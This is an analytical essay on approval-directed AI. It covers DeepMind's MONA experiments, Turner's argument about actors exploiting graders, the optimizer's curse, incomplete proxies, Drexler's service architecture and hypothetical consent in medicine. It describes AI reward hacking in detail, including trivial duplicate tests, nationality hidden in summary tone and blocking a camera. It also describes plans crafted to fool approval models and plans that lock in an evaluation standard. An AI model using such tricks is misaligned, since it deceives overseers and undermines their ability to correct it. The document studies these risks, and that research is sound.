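Demski's bridge-building example shows why the problem of trust is difficult. Suppose people label examples to teach a system what counts as building a bridge. The system could learn the intended concept, or it could learn "whatever the labelers marked as a bridge". The second concept fits the examples at least as well, because it also fits the labelers' mistakes, and no further labeled example can rule it out. An approval model could similarly learn to predict what its raters marked as acceptable when its designers wanted to know what residents would endorse. Demski suggests asking people about invented cases in which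 the two concepts give different answers, including worlds where nobody is labeling anything. People would also need to understand what the system had learned, which is itself a hard problem.

### Human pride as an existence proof

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, revisited the idea in March 2026 in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*. IDA is iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's scheme for building such agents by strengthening the overseer and the agent together. Byrnes doubts that the scheme would produce very powerful AI, but thinks approval direction is worth keeping without it. His evidence is that people already seem to do something similar.

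Byrnes imagines a man called Alex who takes pride in being honest, partly because he admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's praise, and could perhaps get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. But as soon as Alex thinks of the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, so he drops the plan. Alex judges plans by Hugh's imagined reaction before he acts, so deceiving the real Hugh doesn't help a plan pass.

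Byrnes attributes this to Approval Reward, a proposed innate drive that produces a small burst of pleasure when people imagine someone they admire approving of them. If he is right, approval direction is compatible with general intelligence, since people have both. One commenter pointed out a simpler explanation, that Alex fears what will happen if Hugh finds out. In reply to a similar worry, Byrnes cites people who keep to their principles when they are sure nobody will ever know, or even when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it. These cases make it hard to explain all pride as a strategy for winning approval. They don't show how reliable pride is, and many proud people deceive their friends.

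The human example leaves both of Demski's problems open, and Byrnes restates them more concretely. People going about their day consider several plans a second, and useful AI systems might need billions or trillions of evaluations. A real person can't make that many, so a learned substitute has to, and it may diverge from the person. Even an accurate substitute limits the system to what the person can judge. An AI inventing new nanotechnology might consider a plan that involves concepts Hugh has never heard of, and an accurate imitation of Hugh would not know how to evaluate it.

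In the comments, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, worried that no feedback loop would correct imagined approval if it drifted away from what is actually good. A person who seeks the approval of living colleagues at least hears from them when he goes wrong. Dai also suggested that brilliant people tend to choose mathematics, where others can check their work, over philosophy and long-term strategy, where such checks are much weaker. If so, people have the same limitation as approval-directed AI, and their example doesn't show how to overcome it.

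Byrnes replied that he was studying what brains can do, regardless of what most people mainly do, and that he had no finished plan for aligning AI. He thinks pride develops from a lifetime of real approval but isn't a plan to win more of it. This leaves Dai's objection largely unanswered. Real approval over a lifetime may have trained Alex's imagined Hugh, but Alex's decisions today depend on how well that training carries over to situations Hugh never commented on. Developers could add the missing feedback by regularly asking real people to judge a sample of the model's predictions. They would then have to keep the planner from influencing those people, which brings back part of the problem that the imagined evaluator solved.

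### Rewarding foresight instead of results

The main experimental test of a related idea comes from Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method whose name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It applies approval during training, while Christiano's Arthur applies it when choosing an action. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for every reward that follows. If rᵢ is the immediate reward at step i and the task lasts T steps, training favors the action with the highest expected value of

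rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

(leaving aside any discount for later rewards). MONA favors the action with the highest

rᵢ + Fᵢ

where Fᵢ is an overseer's judgment, made without seeing the results, of how useful the step will be later. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but its foresight comes from the overseer.

The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which several steps together earn a high reward in a way the designers would not want. A MONA agent gets no reward for setting up a later exploit unless the setup itself looks good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In their main comparisons, both methods received the same feedback, but only ordinary reinforcement learning gave earlier steps credit for later rewards.

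In one setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was exploiting this omission. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Its reward rose while its score on separate, high-quality tests fell. The MONA model earned less reward but wrote better programs. Both results held across ten training runs.

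The second setting involved loan applications that the researchers had constructed so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision. Cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model first summarized an application, with a penalty for any hint of nationality, and then decided from the summary alone. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was

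0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

MONA came close to that score. Ordinary training scored well above it with almost no penalty, because the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described identical finances more harshly when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary model's score dropped sharply and the MONA model's did not.

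The third setting was a four-by-four grid in which an agent pushes a box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and collect a second point. Agents that planned many steps ahead learned to block the camera, while MONA agents pushed in one box and stopped. MONA also removed the trick from an agent that already used it when training began, so the method does more than keep agents from discovering it.

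The researchers designed these small tests to make a particular kind of cheating possible and easy to see. The language models took only two steps per task, and the researchers told the programming model to be a "bad programmer" so that it had room to improve. The tests do clearly show that the same imperfect ratings can produce cheating or honest work, depending on whether later rewards count.

### When approval depends on results

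The protection disappeared when the researchers made approval depend on outcomes. In the loan setting, they had a frozen copy of a model make a decision from each summary and used the result as that summary's approval. The agent learned to influence the frozen model through the tone of its writing, and nationality again determined the decisions.

Farquhar and colleagues expect safety to decline as approval depends more on results. They consider it fairly safe for an overseer to predict how useful an action will be, but less safe to leave the prediction to a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, in which traders bet on what will happen. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary, correctly predict a high reward, and push up the approval without explaining why. An approval model could make the same mistake, because as it gets better at predicting people's eventual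 verdicts, it also gets better at predicting those of people who have been fooled.

This puts MONA in some tension with Drexler's design loop for the bus terminal, since scoring simulated results catches harms that an overseer judging from the plan alone would miss. But if developers train the design service on those scores, it can learn to exploit gaps in the simulation as well as mistakes in the approval model. Farquhar and colleagues think that using simulated outcomes of the agent's own behavior loses most of MONA's benefits, although it at least prevents training from rewarding tricks that the simulator can't represent.

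### The price and the limits

MONA agents will usually earn less of the measured reward than agents trained in the ordinary way. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate what might be lost with Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. The move baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved of it in advance. A MONA agent may still exceed human performance, however. The researchers prove that if approval equals the value an expert would expect to achieve from the next position onward, an optimal MONA agent does at least as well as that expert. It can improve on each of the expert's choices while still relying on the expert's view of what comes next.

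An agent can still cheat within a single step. Some models in the programming tests wrote code that listed the expected test answers, and a model can flatter a user in one reply. According to the formal analysis, a MONA agent also retains an incentive to influence the approval for its current step, for example by making an action sound better than it is. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a blog post also called *MONA*, add that there are no guarantees over many steps either, since a harmful course of action might happen to look best at every step.

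Choosing the size of a step is therefore difficult for anyone who uses an approval model. A planner that submits a ten-year bus network as one proposal has a lot of room to hide a trick in it. If it submits one stop at a time, each proposal is easy to judge, but the network may again drift gradually from coverage toward ridership. People would need to review occasionally where the small steps have led, without letting the results become a reward for the earlier steps.

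In early 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time, because they thought people could still detect and fix most reward hacking. A reader of the blog post asked whether agents would learn to fool their judges. Shah replied that a weak agent booking a restaurant might click a wrong link with the overseer's approval, but the overseer would then approve of going back. He therefore expected the agent to be inefficient rather than useless. This reply is less helpful for stronger agents, because an overseer might not recognize their mistakes a step later.

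Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the overseer in the grid game with a learned approval model. In the original team's published data, ordinary training led to camera blocking in 91.5% of games, while MONA with perfect approval reduced this to zero and produced the intended behavior in 99.9%. Heath trained one simple classifier to predict intended behavior and another to predict cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as the reward. The best version never cheated, but it produced the intended behavior in only 11.9% of games.

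That zero is weak evidence that a learned approval model is safe, because an agent that rarely completes the task has few chances to cheat. Heath trained this version for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most versions only once. With more training, the agent might learn to do the task properly or learn where the classifiers are wrong.

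## The case that the combined system optimizes its own proxy

If a city builds whichever draft has the highest predicted approval, M(x), its planner and approval model together search for high scores, including those the model gives by mistake. A stronger planner writes more drafts, and stranger ones, so it has more chances to produce one that the model scores too high.

Critics object to using the model's scores to choose plans. Their argument doesn't assume that either service has a hidden agenda. They can grant Drexler that the model is bounded and frozen, and grant Christiano that the planner never tampers with the model or with anyone's opinions.

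### Graders and the plans that fool them

*Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, a 2022 post by Alex Turner and Garrett Baker, discusses systems made of an actor, which proposes plans, and a grader, which scores them. Suppose developers who want diamonds build a grader that estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce, then train the actor to find plans with high grades. If the training succeeds, the actor looks for high grades, which it can get either by making many diamonds or by causing the grader to overestimate the number. The "adversarial inputs" of the title are plans that score well because they exploit the grader's errors.

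Turner illustrates this with a mother whose son is goofing off at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. At first both versions of him behave alike. Then the boy who cares about ratings realizes that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and that his mental model of her gives slightly better ratings to days he spends near the gym. He studies a little less. Once he is clever enough, he discovers that scribbling certain runes on a blackboard and tilting his head 63 degrees makes his model of her return 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The boy who cares about hard work can also make mistakes, but he doesn't search for them.

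The boy in this story consults a mental model of his mother. He never alters the model, and nothing happens to his real mother, so the fixes for wireheading don't help him. An agent that judges plans by Hugh's present opinion can likewise look for plans that the present Hugh would overrate.

Turner doubts that making the grader smarter as the actor gets smarter would solve the problem. Judging a plan is usually easier than devising one, but that advantage may vanish when the actor knows how the grader works and targets its weak points. In a follow-up post the same year, he put his personal estimate at about 95% that developers would fail to train a grader that is secure against an equally capable actor, and about 90% that they would fail even if the grader were somewhat smarter. He is also pessimistic because the problem seems just as hard for trivial goals, such as petting dogs or moving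 a single strawberry, which suggests that the fault lies in the design and not in the complexity of human values.

Turner applies the argument to Christiano's approval-directed agents. Arthur, the agent in Christiano's proposal, picks one action at a time, so he has far fewer options than a planner choosing among whole sequences of actions. A bus planner that can only put a stop on one of four street corners has few ways to fool anyone. But if an action can be three paragraphs of English, Turner expects a smart approval-directed agent to find texts that its model of the overseer badly overrates. Christiano's proposal to keep actions small therefore has to limit how much each action can express as well as how much it can do.

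Turner's objection doesn't cover every use of a grader. Someone who thinks of three plans and picks the one that feels best is using a grader, but isn't searching for the plan that would feel best of all. A grader that accepts only a short list of plans its designers wrote down leaves nothing to exploit. Turner also exempts graders that developers use only to give rewards during training, because the trained system may come to care about diamonds rather than the grades. His argument therefore applies most strongly to an approval model used for ranking, and not to one that fills gaps in the council's request or flags questions for it.

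### What the commenters answered

Rohin Shah asked what the alternative was. A mother who tries to give her son the right values can also get them slightly wrong. He may come to value challenging work so much that he enrolls in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Developers who reward a system for making diamonds may mistakenly reward it for a picture of diamonds. Shah also thought a grader could be good enough without being perfect, as long as the particular actor it was grading couldn't exploit its errors. The grader could examine the finished plan, the reasoning behind it, and even the actor's whole training history.

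Turner replied that slightly wrong values usually do limited damage, while a single overrated plan among an enormous number can ruin everything if the actor is looking for it. The two never agreed on which approach was harder. Shah's suggestion about reasoning is practical for an approval model, which can rate a proposal to close forty stops differently if its input shows that the planner reworded the proposal three hundred times. But including the reasoning also gives the planner more text to slant.

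Wei Dai pointed out that organizations already face this problem. Charity funders receive proposals written to impress them, and they respond by improving their evaluations, without concluding that grant-making is doomed. Turner answered that funders who could design their applicants from scratch would be foolish to make them care only about getting a high score. This is good advice for a developer who builds both the planner and the approval model, but a city that buys planning services from competing vendors is in a position closer to a grant-maker's.

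Dai also worried that a company whose AI takes the best-scoring plan it can find may beat one whose AI settles for a decent plan. Turner thought the opposite, because an exhaustive search wastes computing power on dangerous plans and then more on defending the grader against them. Another commenter added that an agent that considered the consequences of choosing plans this way would foresee being fooled and drop the method. That argument works for an agent whose goal is diamonds, but a program that sorts drafts by M(x) doesn't predict the consequences of its own selection method.

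A further commenter argued that practical systems don't simply take the top score, since their estimates are too uncertain. They would use something closer to softmax, a rule that picks each option with a probability proportional to

exp(score)

so that better-scoring options win more often but not always. Dai replied that when one option scores far above the rest, softmax picks it nearly every time. With a lead of 10 points, the odds over any one rival are about 22,000 to 1. Softmax therefore protects against small errors in the scores, but gives little protection against the rare plan that the model overrates enormously.

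### The best of a hundred plans

A simple calculation shows how much a search for high scores can gain, and when it gains nothing. For this example, drop the 0-to-1 scale and let an average draft have a real approval of 0. Real approval, A, varies from draft to draft with a normal distribution of variance 1. The model's score is

M = A + E

where E is the model's error, which is independent of A and also normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The variances add, so M has variance 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 is about 2.51 on average. The top score among 100 drafts is therefore about

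1.41 × 2.51 ≈ 3.5

A and E have the same distribution and M is their sum, so if we know only M, we should expect each to account for half of it. The expected real approval of a draft that scores m is therefore m/2. For the winning draft, this is about 1.8, and the other half of its score is error.

| Number of drafts | Average top score | Real approval of the top scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
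| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

The highest-scoring draft tends to be worse than its score, an effect decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. Ranking drafts by score is still a good idea in every row of the table, because a larger search finds a better network. A council can halve all the scores to get a realistic forecast, but the same draft stays on top. If some scores are less reliable than others, discounting those more heavily can lead to a better choice. But as Turner notes, the discounts are estimates too, and a wide search will tend to find the drafts for which they are wrong.

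The encouraging pattern in the table depends on large errors being extremely rare, as they are in a normal distribution. Suppose instead that the chance of an error larger than e shrinks only as 1/e³ when e is large. One draft in 1,000 then has an error above 10. Real approval is still normal, so only about one draft in 3.5 million has a real approval above 5. A draft that scores 10 or more is therefore almost certainly an ordinary draft with a huge error rather than an excellent one with a moderate error. As the number of drafts grows, the top score keeps rising, but the winner's expected real approval falls back toward 0, which the city could have matched by picking a draft at random. This example shows why the harm depends on how often a proxy makes very large errors, as found in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, discussed earlier.

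The same thing can happen on a 0-to-1 scale, where no error can exceed 1, if some bad plans score 0.999 and the best honest ones score 0.98. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent of the plan's quality, but they may not be. A planner can learn to produce the kinds of drafts the model overrates, and the changes that raise their scores may make the bus service worse. The result could then be worse than a random draft. Determining which of these cases applies to a particular approval model requires measurement.

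### What a filter catches

Using the model as a filter looks safer, since the council or the planner still chooses among the drafts that pass. Suppose a filter passes 95% of good plans and only 5% of bad ones. If half of 10,000 proposals are bad, 250 of the 5,000 bad plans pass, along with 4,750 of the 5,000 good ones. Bad plans make up

250 ÷ (250 + 4,750) = 5%

of what the council sees. Now suppose a different planner sends 10,000 proposals of which 99% are bad. The filter passes 495 of the 9,900 bad plans and 95 of the 100 good ones, and the bad share is

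495 ÷ (495 + 95) ≈ 84%

The filter has the same accuracy in both cases, so a vendor could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate to either city.

A planner could easily produce mostly bad proposals without malice. If it maximizes riders per dollar, the networks it ranks highest may all skip the hilly streets where buses are slow and many residents are old. The filter's rejection rate would at least warn the council. The filter rejects half of the balanced planner's proposals but about 94% of this planner's, and a council that sees 94% of proposals fail should ask what the planner is optimizing for.

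That clue disappears if the planner learns to pass. The 5% figure describes bad plans that nobody has tailored to the filter. If a planner submits variations of one bad plan, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 14 gets through is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%

and with 60 variations it is about 95%. Similar plans tend to get similar scores, so blind rewording would probably succeed less often than this. Revision guided by the scores could succeed much more often.

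FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) draws the same distinction for any "helper" model that assists or oversees another system. The main system is more likely to exploit the helper if its training signal comes from the helper, or if it understands its situation well enough to recognize that an exploit would help it reach its goal. Exploits are less likely when the main system's goal has little to do with the helper's output. The risk also grows with the computing power available to search for exploits. By this reasoning, a filter protects a city better if the planner never sees the scores and developers never train the planner on them, because the planner can then satisfy the filter only by luck or by writing a good plan.

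### Proxies that leave something out

Unlike the model discussed so far, whose errors are scattered, the proxy in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) consistently ignores some of what people care about. In the paper's mathematical model, the world has L attributes, and people's utility rises with each of them, but limited resources prevent all of them from rising together. The machine receives a proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes. It keeps changing the world to raise the proxy, which either reaches its maximum or grows without limit.

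They prove that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the process would not have settled, because the machine could lower that attribute, spend the freed resources on one that the proxy counts, and get a higher score.

Their example is a system that recommends posts on a social network. People's overall utility is the sum of four values: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. For illustration, suppose that the four values start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and that none can fall below zero.

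| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the machine helps, because revenue and engagement had been neglected and were worth raising. After the midpoint, the proxy keeps rising but people lose more than they gain, and they end up worse off than when they started.

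The loss in the table is modest because the missing values cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. The first is that, for any level of utility u, the achievable states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that some missing attribute can fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimizing any fixed proxy that omits even one attribute eventually drives utility down to u or lower, however low u is. This holds regardless of how the machine searches or which attributes the designers include.

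An approval model can react to anything in a plan's description, not just a fixed list of attributes, so the theorem applies most directly to whatever the description leaves out, such as the night-shift nurses with no ride home. If the planner never has to describe their journeys, it can keep cutting them to make improvements that do appear in the description. The theorem also assumes that the machine optimizes the proxy as far as possible. A service with a small budget may stop near the middle row of the table, where optimizing the proxy has only helped. This supports Drexler's bounds, although nobody could tell from the proxy alone when to stop.

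Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is for the machine to hold the missing attributes constant. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain, but it is hard to hold constant a long list of things nobody has written down. The second is for people to replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. This guarantees improvement only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how fast people react. If it can waste resources, switching it off at once gives people the best guarantee they can get. Under some further assumptions, combining the two remedies leads to the best achievable state.

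For the bus city, the theory favors a planner that changes a few routes between council reviews over one that redraws the whole network overnight. The theory also depends on the council still being able to replace the proxy, which was part of the test for an external goal.

### Can a bounded service write an unbounded plan?

Drexler expects bounded services to lack dangerous instrumental goals, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. In 2019 Wei Dai asked Rohin Shah, who had summarized Drexler's report, why somebody couldn't create a dangerous general agent by connecting a service that makes plans to one that carries them out and giving them internet access. Shah answered that the planner might think for an hour and stop, and the executor might carry out one step at a time, so both would be bounded. He thought the combination would be generally intelligent without acquiring dangerous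 instrumental goals.

Dai then imagined asking the plan maker for a cure for cancer, and questioned why a one-hour limit would stop it from producing a plan that causes human extinction and deceives anyone who might interfere. The limit applies to the plan maker's computing time, but a plan written in an hour can take decades to carry out. A person who read the plan could reject it, but someone in a hurry to build a powerful system might remove whatever made the plans readable and have the plan maker write them for machines.

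Shah admitted that he had "said the wrong thing" and revised his answer. The harmful subgoals would exist "one level up", in the plan rather than in the service that wrote it. The service would have no goal of deceiving anyone, even if its plan called for deception. Shah felt this made the problem easier but said he couldn't really explain why.

Later in the exchange he gave a better reason, which is that separating planning from execution lets people read a plan before it is carried out and use a model of human approval to check that it serves the right goal. A single opaque agent produces no plan to inspect and may resist a change of goal. Shah added that supervising such an agent would require an approval model that was itself a powerful agent, and that this model might manipulate people to make their opinions easier to predict. An approval service in Drexler's scheme doesn't search over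 ways to influence people, so it has no tendency to manipulate them.

I find Shah's reply convincing for the cancer plan as Dai describes it, because almost any approval model would reject human extinction without a theory of the planner's motives. The reply is weaker for plans whose harm is hard to see. The checkpoint between planning and execution is a filter, so its effectiveness depends on how many bad plans reach it and how closely they match the kinds it wrongly approves. The checkpoint also has to exist, and Shah agreed with Dai that this was an important point of disagreement and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to persuade everyone.

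### Will the services merge?

Shah expects the boundaries between services to weaken. He thinks that for any task, a single integrated system will outperform separate parts once developers have enough data and computing power. Greater integration would leave fewer places to inspect a plan.

Richard Ngo argues in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many complex tasks also don't divide neatly. While writing his critique, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He doubts that one service could hold that impression while another wrote the essay.

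Ngo also expects pressure to remove people. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or on another AI's way of carrying it out, the company has no reason to keep paying the chief executive. The separate systems would then consolidate into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value. He says Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. The bus city could end up with such a system too. If officials approve every network that has passed the model, somebody will propose ending their meetings to save money.

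Even if the parts stay separate, something has to coordinate them. Ngo imagines an overseer service that combines the others to perform new tasks. It would need a broad understanding of the world, and perhaps very long training episodes in which it carried out and monitored complex plans. If the overseer had a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue that goal. In a system with an approval model, the overseer would also decide which descriptions the model received, so it could get a bad plan approved even if the model correctly predicted human approval of every description.

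In the discussion that followed, Shah compared a human executive with a driver using Google Maps, who follows nearly every instruction but checks that the route doesn't lead onto a closed road. Such checks needn't slow a company down much. Ngo thought this amounted to letting the AI run things while a person stood ready to stop it, much as a board of directors oversees a chief executive. Shah answered that people do have significant control over chief executives. They do, but a board needs some way to notice problems, and profits that look good can hide many of them.

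Drexler's report for the Future of Humanity Institute argues that a group's choices may fit no utility function, and points out that a group also differs from a single agent in its structure. A client can talk to one member or to its competitor, and anyone who treats the group as a single entity assumes the client can't. A council that distrusts one planner can ask a rival for a different network, or give the plan to a critic tasked with finding faults. Drexler regards such conflict within the system as useful.

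This is a good answer to the claim that services must merge, but Ngo predicts that companies will choose to merge them. In his report, Drexler accepts that people could combine services into something that behaves like a unitary AGI agent, and he expects harmful interactions among services to be routine. He thinks researchers will learn from these interactions as they occur and so never face a powerful agent unprepared. Ngo thinks a superintelligent system made of services is much less likely to cause a catastrophe than a unified agent. He and Drexler mostly disagree about how long the safer arrangement would last.

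A city can end up optimizing a single proxy even if its planning services never merge. If five independent planners compete and the contract goes to whichever draft scores highest on M, the model that predicts approval, the competition widens the search for drafts that score well on M. Drexler's rival planners and critics protect the council only if it sometimes follows their advice instead of the score.

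### Selecting for a score and wanting one

Critics who say that the combined system "optimizes its proxy" may mean that it selects plans with high scores, or that high scores are the system's own goal, which it would pursue and protect if it could. The evidence for these two claims is very different.

Selection results from how the city connects the services, and a few lines of code that sort drafts by M(x) are enough to produce it. Neither the best-of-100 calculation nor the theorem on incomplete proxies assumes that the machine has goals. Selection can already take a choice away from people, for example when the scores determine the balance between ridership and coverage.

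If the council replaced the approval model M, a program that only sorts drafts by M's scores would sort them by the new model's scores instead. A planner whose own goal was high scores from the old model would have a reason to delay the replacement or hide the failures that prompted it. Neither the arithmetic nor Turner's argument shows that a planner would acquire this goal. Turner assumes an actor that wants high grades and asks what it would do, and he denies that a system trained on a score must end up caring about the score. Whether a planner acquires such a goal depends on how developers train it, including whether they train it jointly with the approval model.

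A selected plan can do what a system with its own goal would do, so the two can be hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose a ten-year transit plan includes a contract that keeps the present approval model in place for the decade, described as "stable evaluation standards". The model gives the plan a good score, the plan is selected, and another service signs the contract. The council can no longer change the standard, although no service had the goal of preventing it from doing so.

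The remedy still depends on the cause. If the problem comes only from selecting the highest-scoring draft, the city can limit how many drafts the planner scores, or have people read the contract before anyone signs it. That limit would do much less to restrain a planner that itself optimized its drafts for high scores, because it could write every draft to exploit the model's mistakes.

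## The case that predicted approval lacks the authority of a person's decision

Even if an approval model made no mistakes for a planner to exploit, its prediction that the council would vote for a new bus network would not be a vote. Philosophers call the agreement someone would have given if asked "hypothetical consent", and they disagree about when, if ever, it can substitute for actual consent.

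### Contracts that nobody signed

The political philosopher John Rawls defended his principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them if they did not know their own talents and tastes. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in *The Original Position* (1973) that nobody had in fact agreed to anything, and that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all".

Dworkin imagines two people playing poker who discover mid-hand that the deck is one card short. One suggests throwing the hand in, but the other refuses because he knows he is about to win. He would certainly have accepted the suggestion if someone had made it before the game, but Dworkin thinks this shows only that the suggestion is fair and sensible. If the player could answer the argument from fairness, the fact that he would have agreed beforehand would give him no further reason to throw the hand in. Similarly,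 a prediction that the council would accept a network is good evidence that the network has merits councillors care about, but it does not commit them to accepting the network.

Sometimes predicted approval is not even good evidence. Another of Dworkin's players would have accepted almost any rule because he badly wanted to play. Nobody asked him, and the fact that he would have given in is no reason to hold him to the rule now. A council might vote for a poor network at midnight before a funding deadline, and a model that predicted votes perfectly would predict that vote too.

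A frozen approval model may also be out of date, because it predicts what people thought when developers collected the data, and the council may have learned something since. Suppose the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday, but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. No court should make her sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Relying on the model could similarly hold the council to an approval it would no longer give.

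Dworkin allows an exception when a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding and has every reason to think he would consent to a transfusion. That expected consent helps justify giving him blood, even if he later converts to another religion and condemns the doctor. The prediction concerns what he wanted at the time of the decision, and he lost nothing by not being consulted.

### Deep commitments and the last word

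In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) tries to explain why hypothetical consent seems to matter for the bleeding man and not for the poker player. He starts from two objections. The first is that consent has force only when someone actually gives it, just as hypothetical water doesn't quench a person's thirst. The second is that the reasons a person would have had for consenting already justify the act, so the hypothetical consent adds nothing.

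His reply to the second objection compares two patients who refuse a life-saving transfusion. One refuses because of a fear of needles that he doesn't identify with, and the other is a Christian Scientist whose faith forbids the treatment. If both lose consciousness, giving blood to the anxious patient no longer seems seriously wrong, but giving it to the Christian Scientist still goes against what matters most to her. The doctor may think her doctrine is false, so the doctrine itself gives him no reason to withhold blood. His reason is that she would have refused it, so her hypothetical refusal has some moral weight of its own.

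Enoch calls the value at stake here nonalienation, or living in line with one's own deep commitments. He distinguishes it from sovereignty, or having the last word over matters that are one's own to decide. If his daughter, worried about his health, refuses to pass him the salt, none of his deep commitments are threatened, but the decision is still his. If he insists, she can't justify refusing by saying that he would have decided differently under other conditions. Hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy the concern for nonalienation, but not the concern for sovereignty.

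Enoch thinks sovereignty is especially important in politics. A dictatorship that always governed in line with its subjects' deep commitments would be better than most, but its subjects would still have no say. The same is true of a planner that acted on perfectly predicted votes. Even if the city got the 60/40 split between ridership and coverage that the council would have voted for, nobody would have actually chosen it. The goal would then not count as external, because part of the test is that people set it.

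Enoch's article gives another example, which he credits to the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil. An absent colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. A model could correctly predict both reactions. Developers could therefore have an approval model predict how people would react to not being consulted, as well as how they would react to the plan. A planner could use that prediction to work out which questions to bring to the council.

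### Patients who cannot speak

Hospitals face the problem of hypothetical consent every day. When a patient can no longer decide and has left no instructions, most American states tell doctors to turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative. The surrogate is supposed to decide as the patient would have, a standard known as substituted judgment.

Surrogates are often wrong about what a patient would decide. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, drew on 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Researchers asked patients what they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and separately asked the surrogates to predict the answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time, and those the patients had chosen did no better than those assigned by law.

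The same analysis found that discussing treatment wishes beforehand didn't improve surrogates' predictions, but the evidence is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review in which the median accuracy was 71%, includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs that linked earlier discussion to better predictions. Some errors probably come from surrogates' own views. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes research suggesting that surrogates' assumptions about life with dementia affect what they recommend.

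Shalowitz and colleagues then tested a simple substitute for surrogates. Their rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and does not want it otherwise. The rule used no information about the patient as an individual, yet it was right in 78.5% of cases, while surrogates who knew the patient well were right in 78.4% of the same scenarios. These scenarios were probably easier than average, and some gave no percentages, so the researchers had to decide how the rule would treat words like "unlikely".

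Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal, the patient preference predictor, in 2014. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they wanted large surveys to record people's age, religion, education, health, values and experiences, along with the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model could then estimate what a particular patient would probably want. Rid and Wendler intended families and doctors to use the estimate when making decisions together.

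Critics objected that treating a woman according to what other people of her age and religion want does not respect her as an individual. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, answered by proposing a personalized version, a large language model fine-tuned on material by or about the patient, such as emails, health records and interviews. They call it a "digital psychological twin". The proposal drew fifteen responses in one journal. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply to those and to others published elsewhere in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*.

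### How accurate are the predictors?

Two of the critics, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, later helped build the first machine-learned prototype. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. They trained one model on demographic data, another on the kind of data found in health records, and a third on richer information about personal preferences. The best accuracy was 70.6%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. All three models were more accurate than the participants' own partners, so outperforming a partner did not require personal knowledge of the participant.

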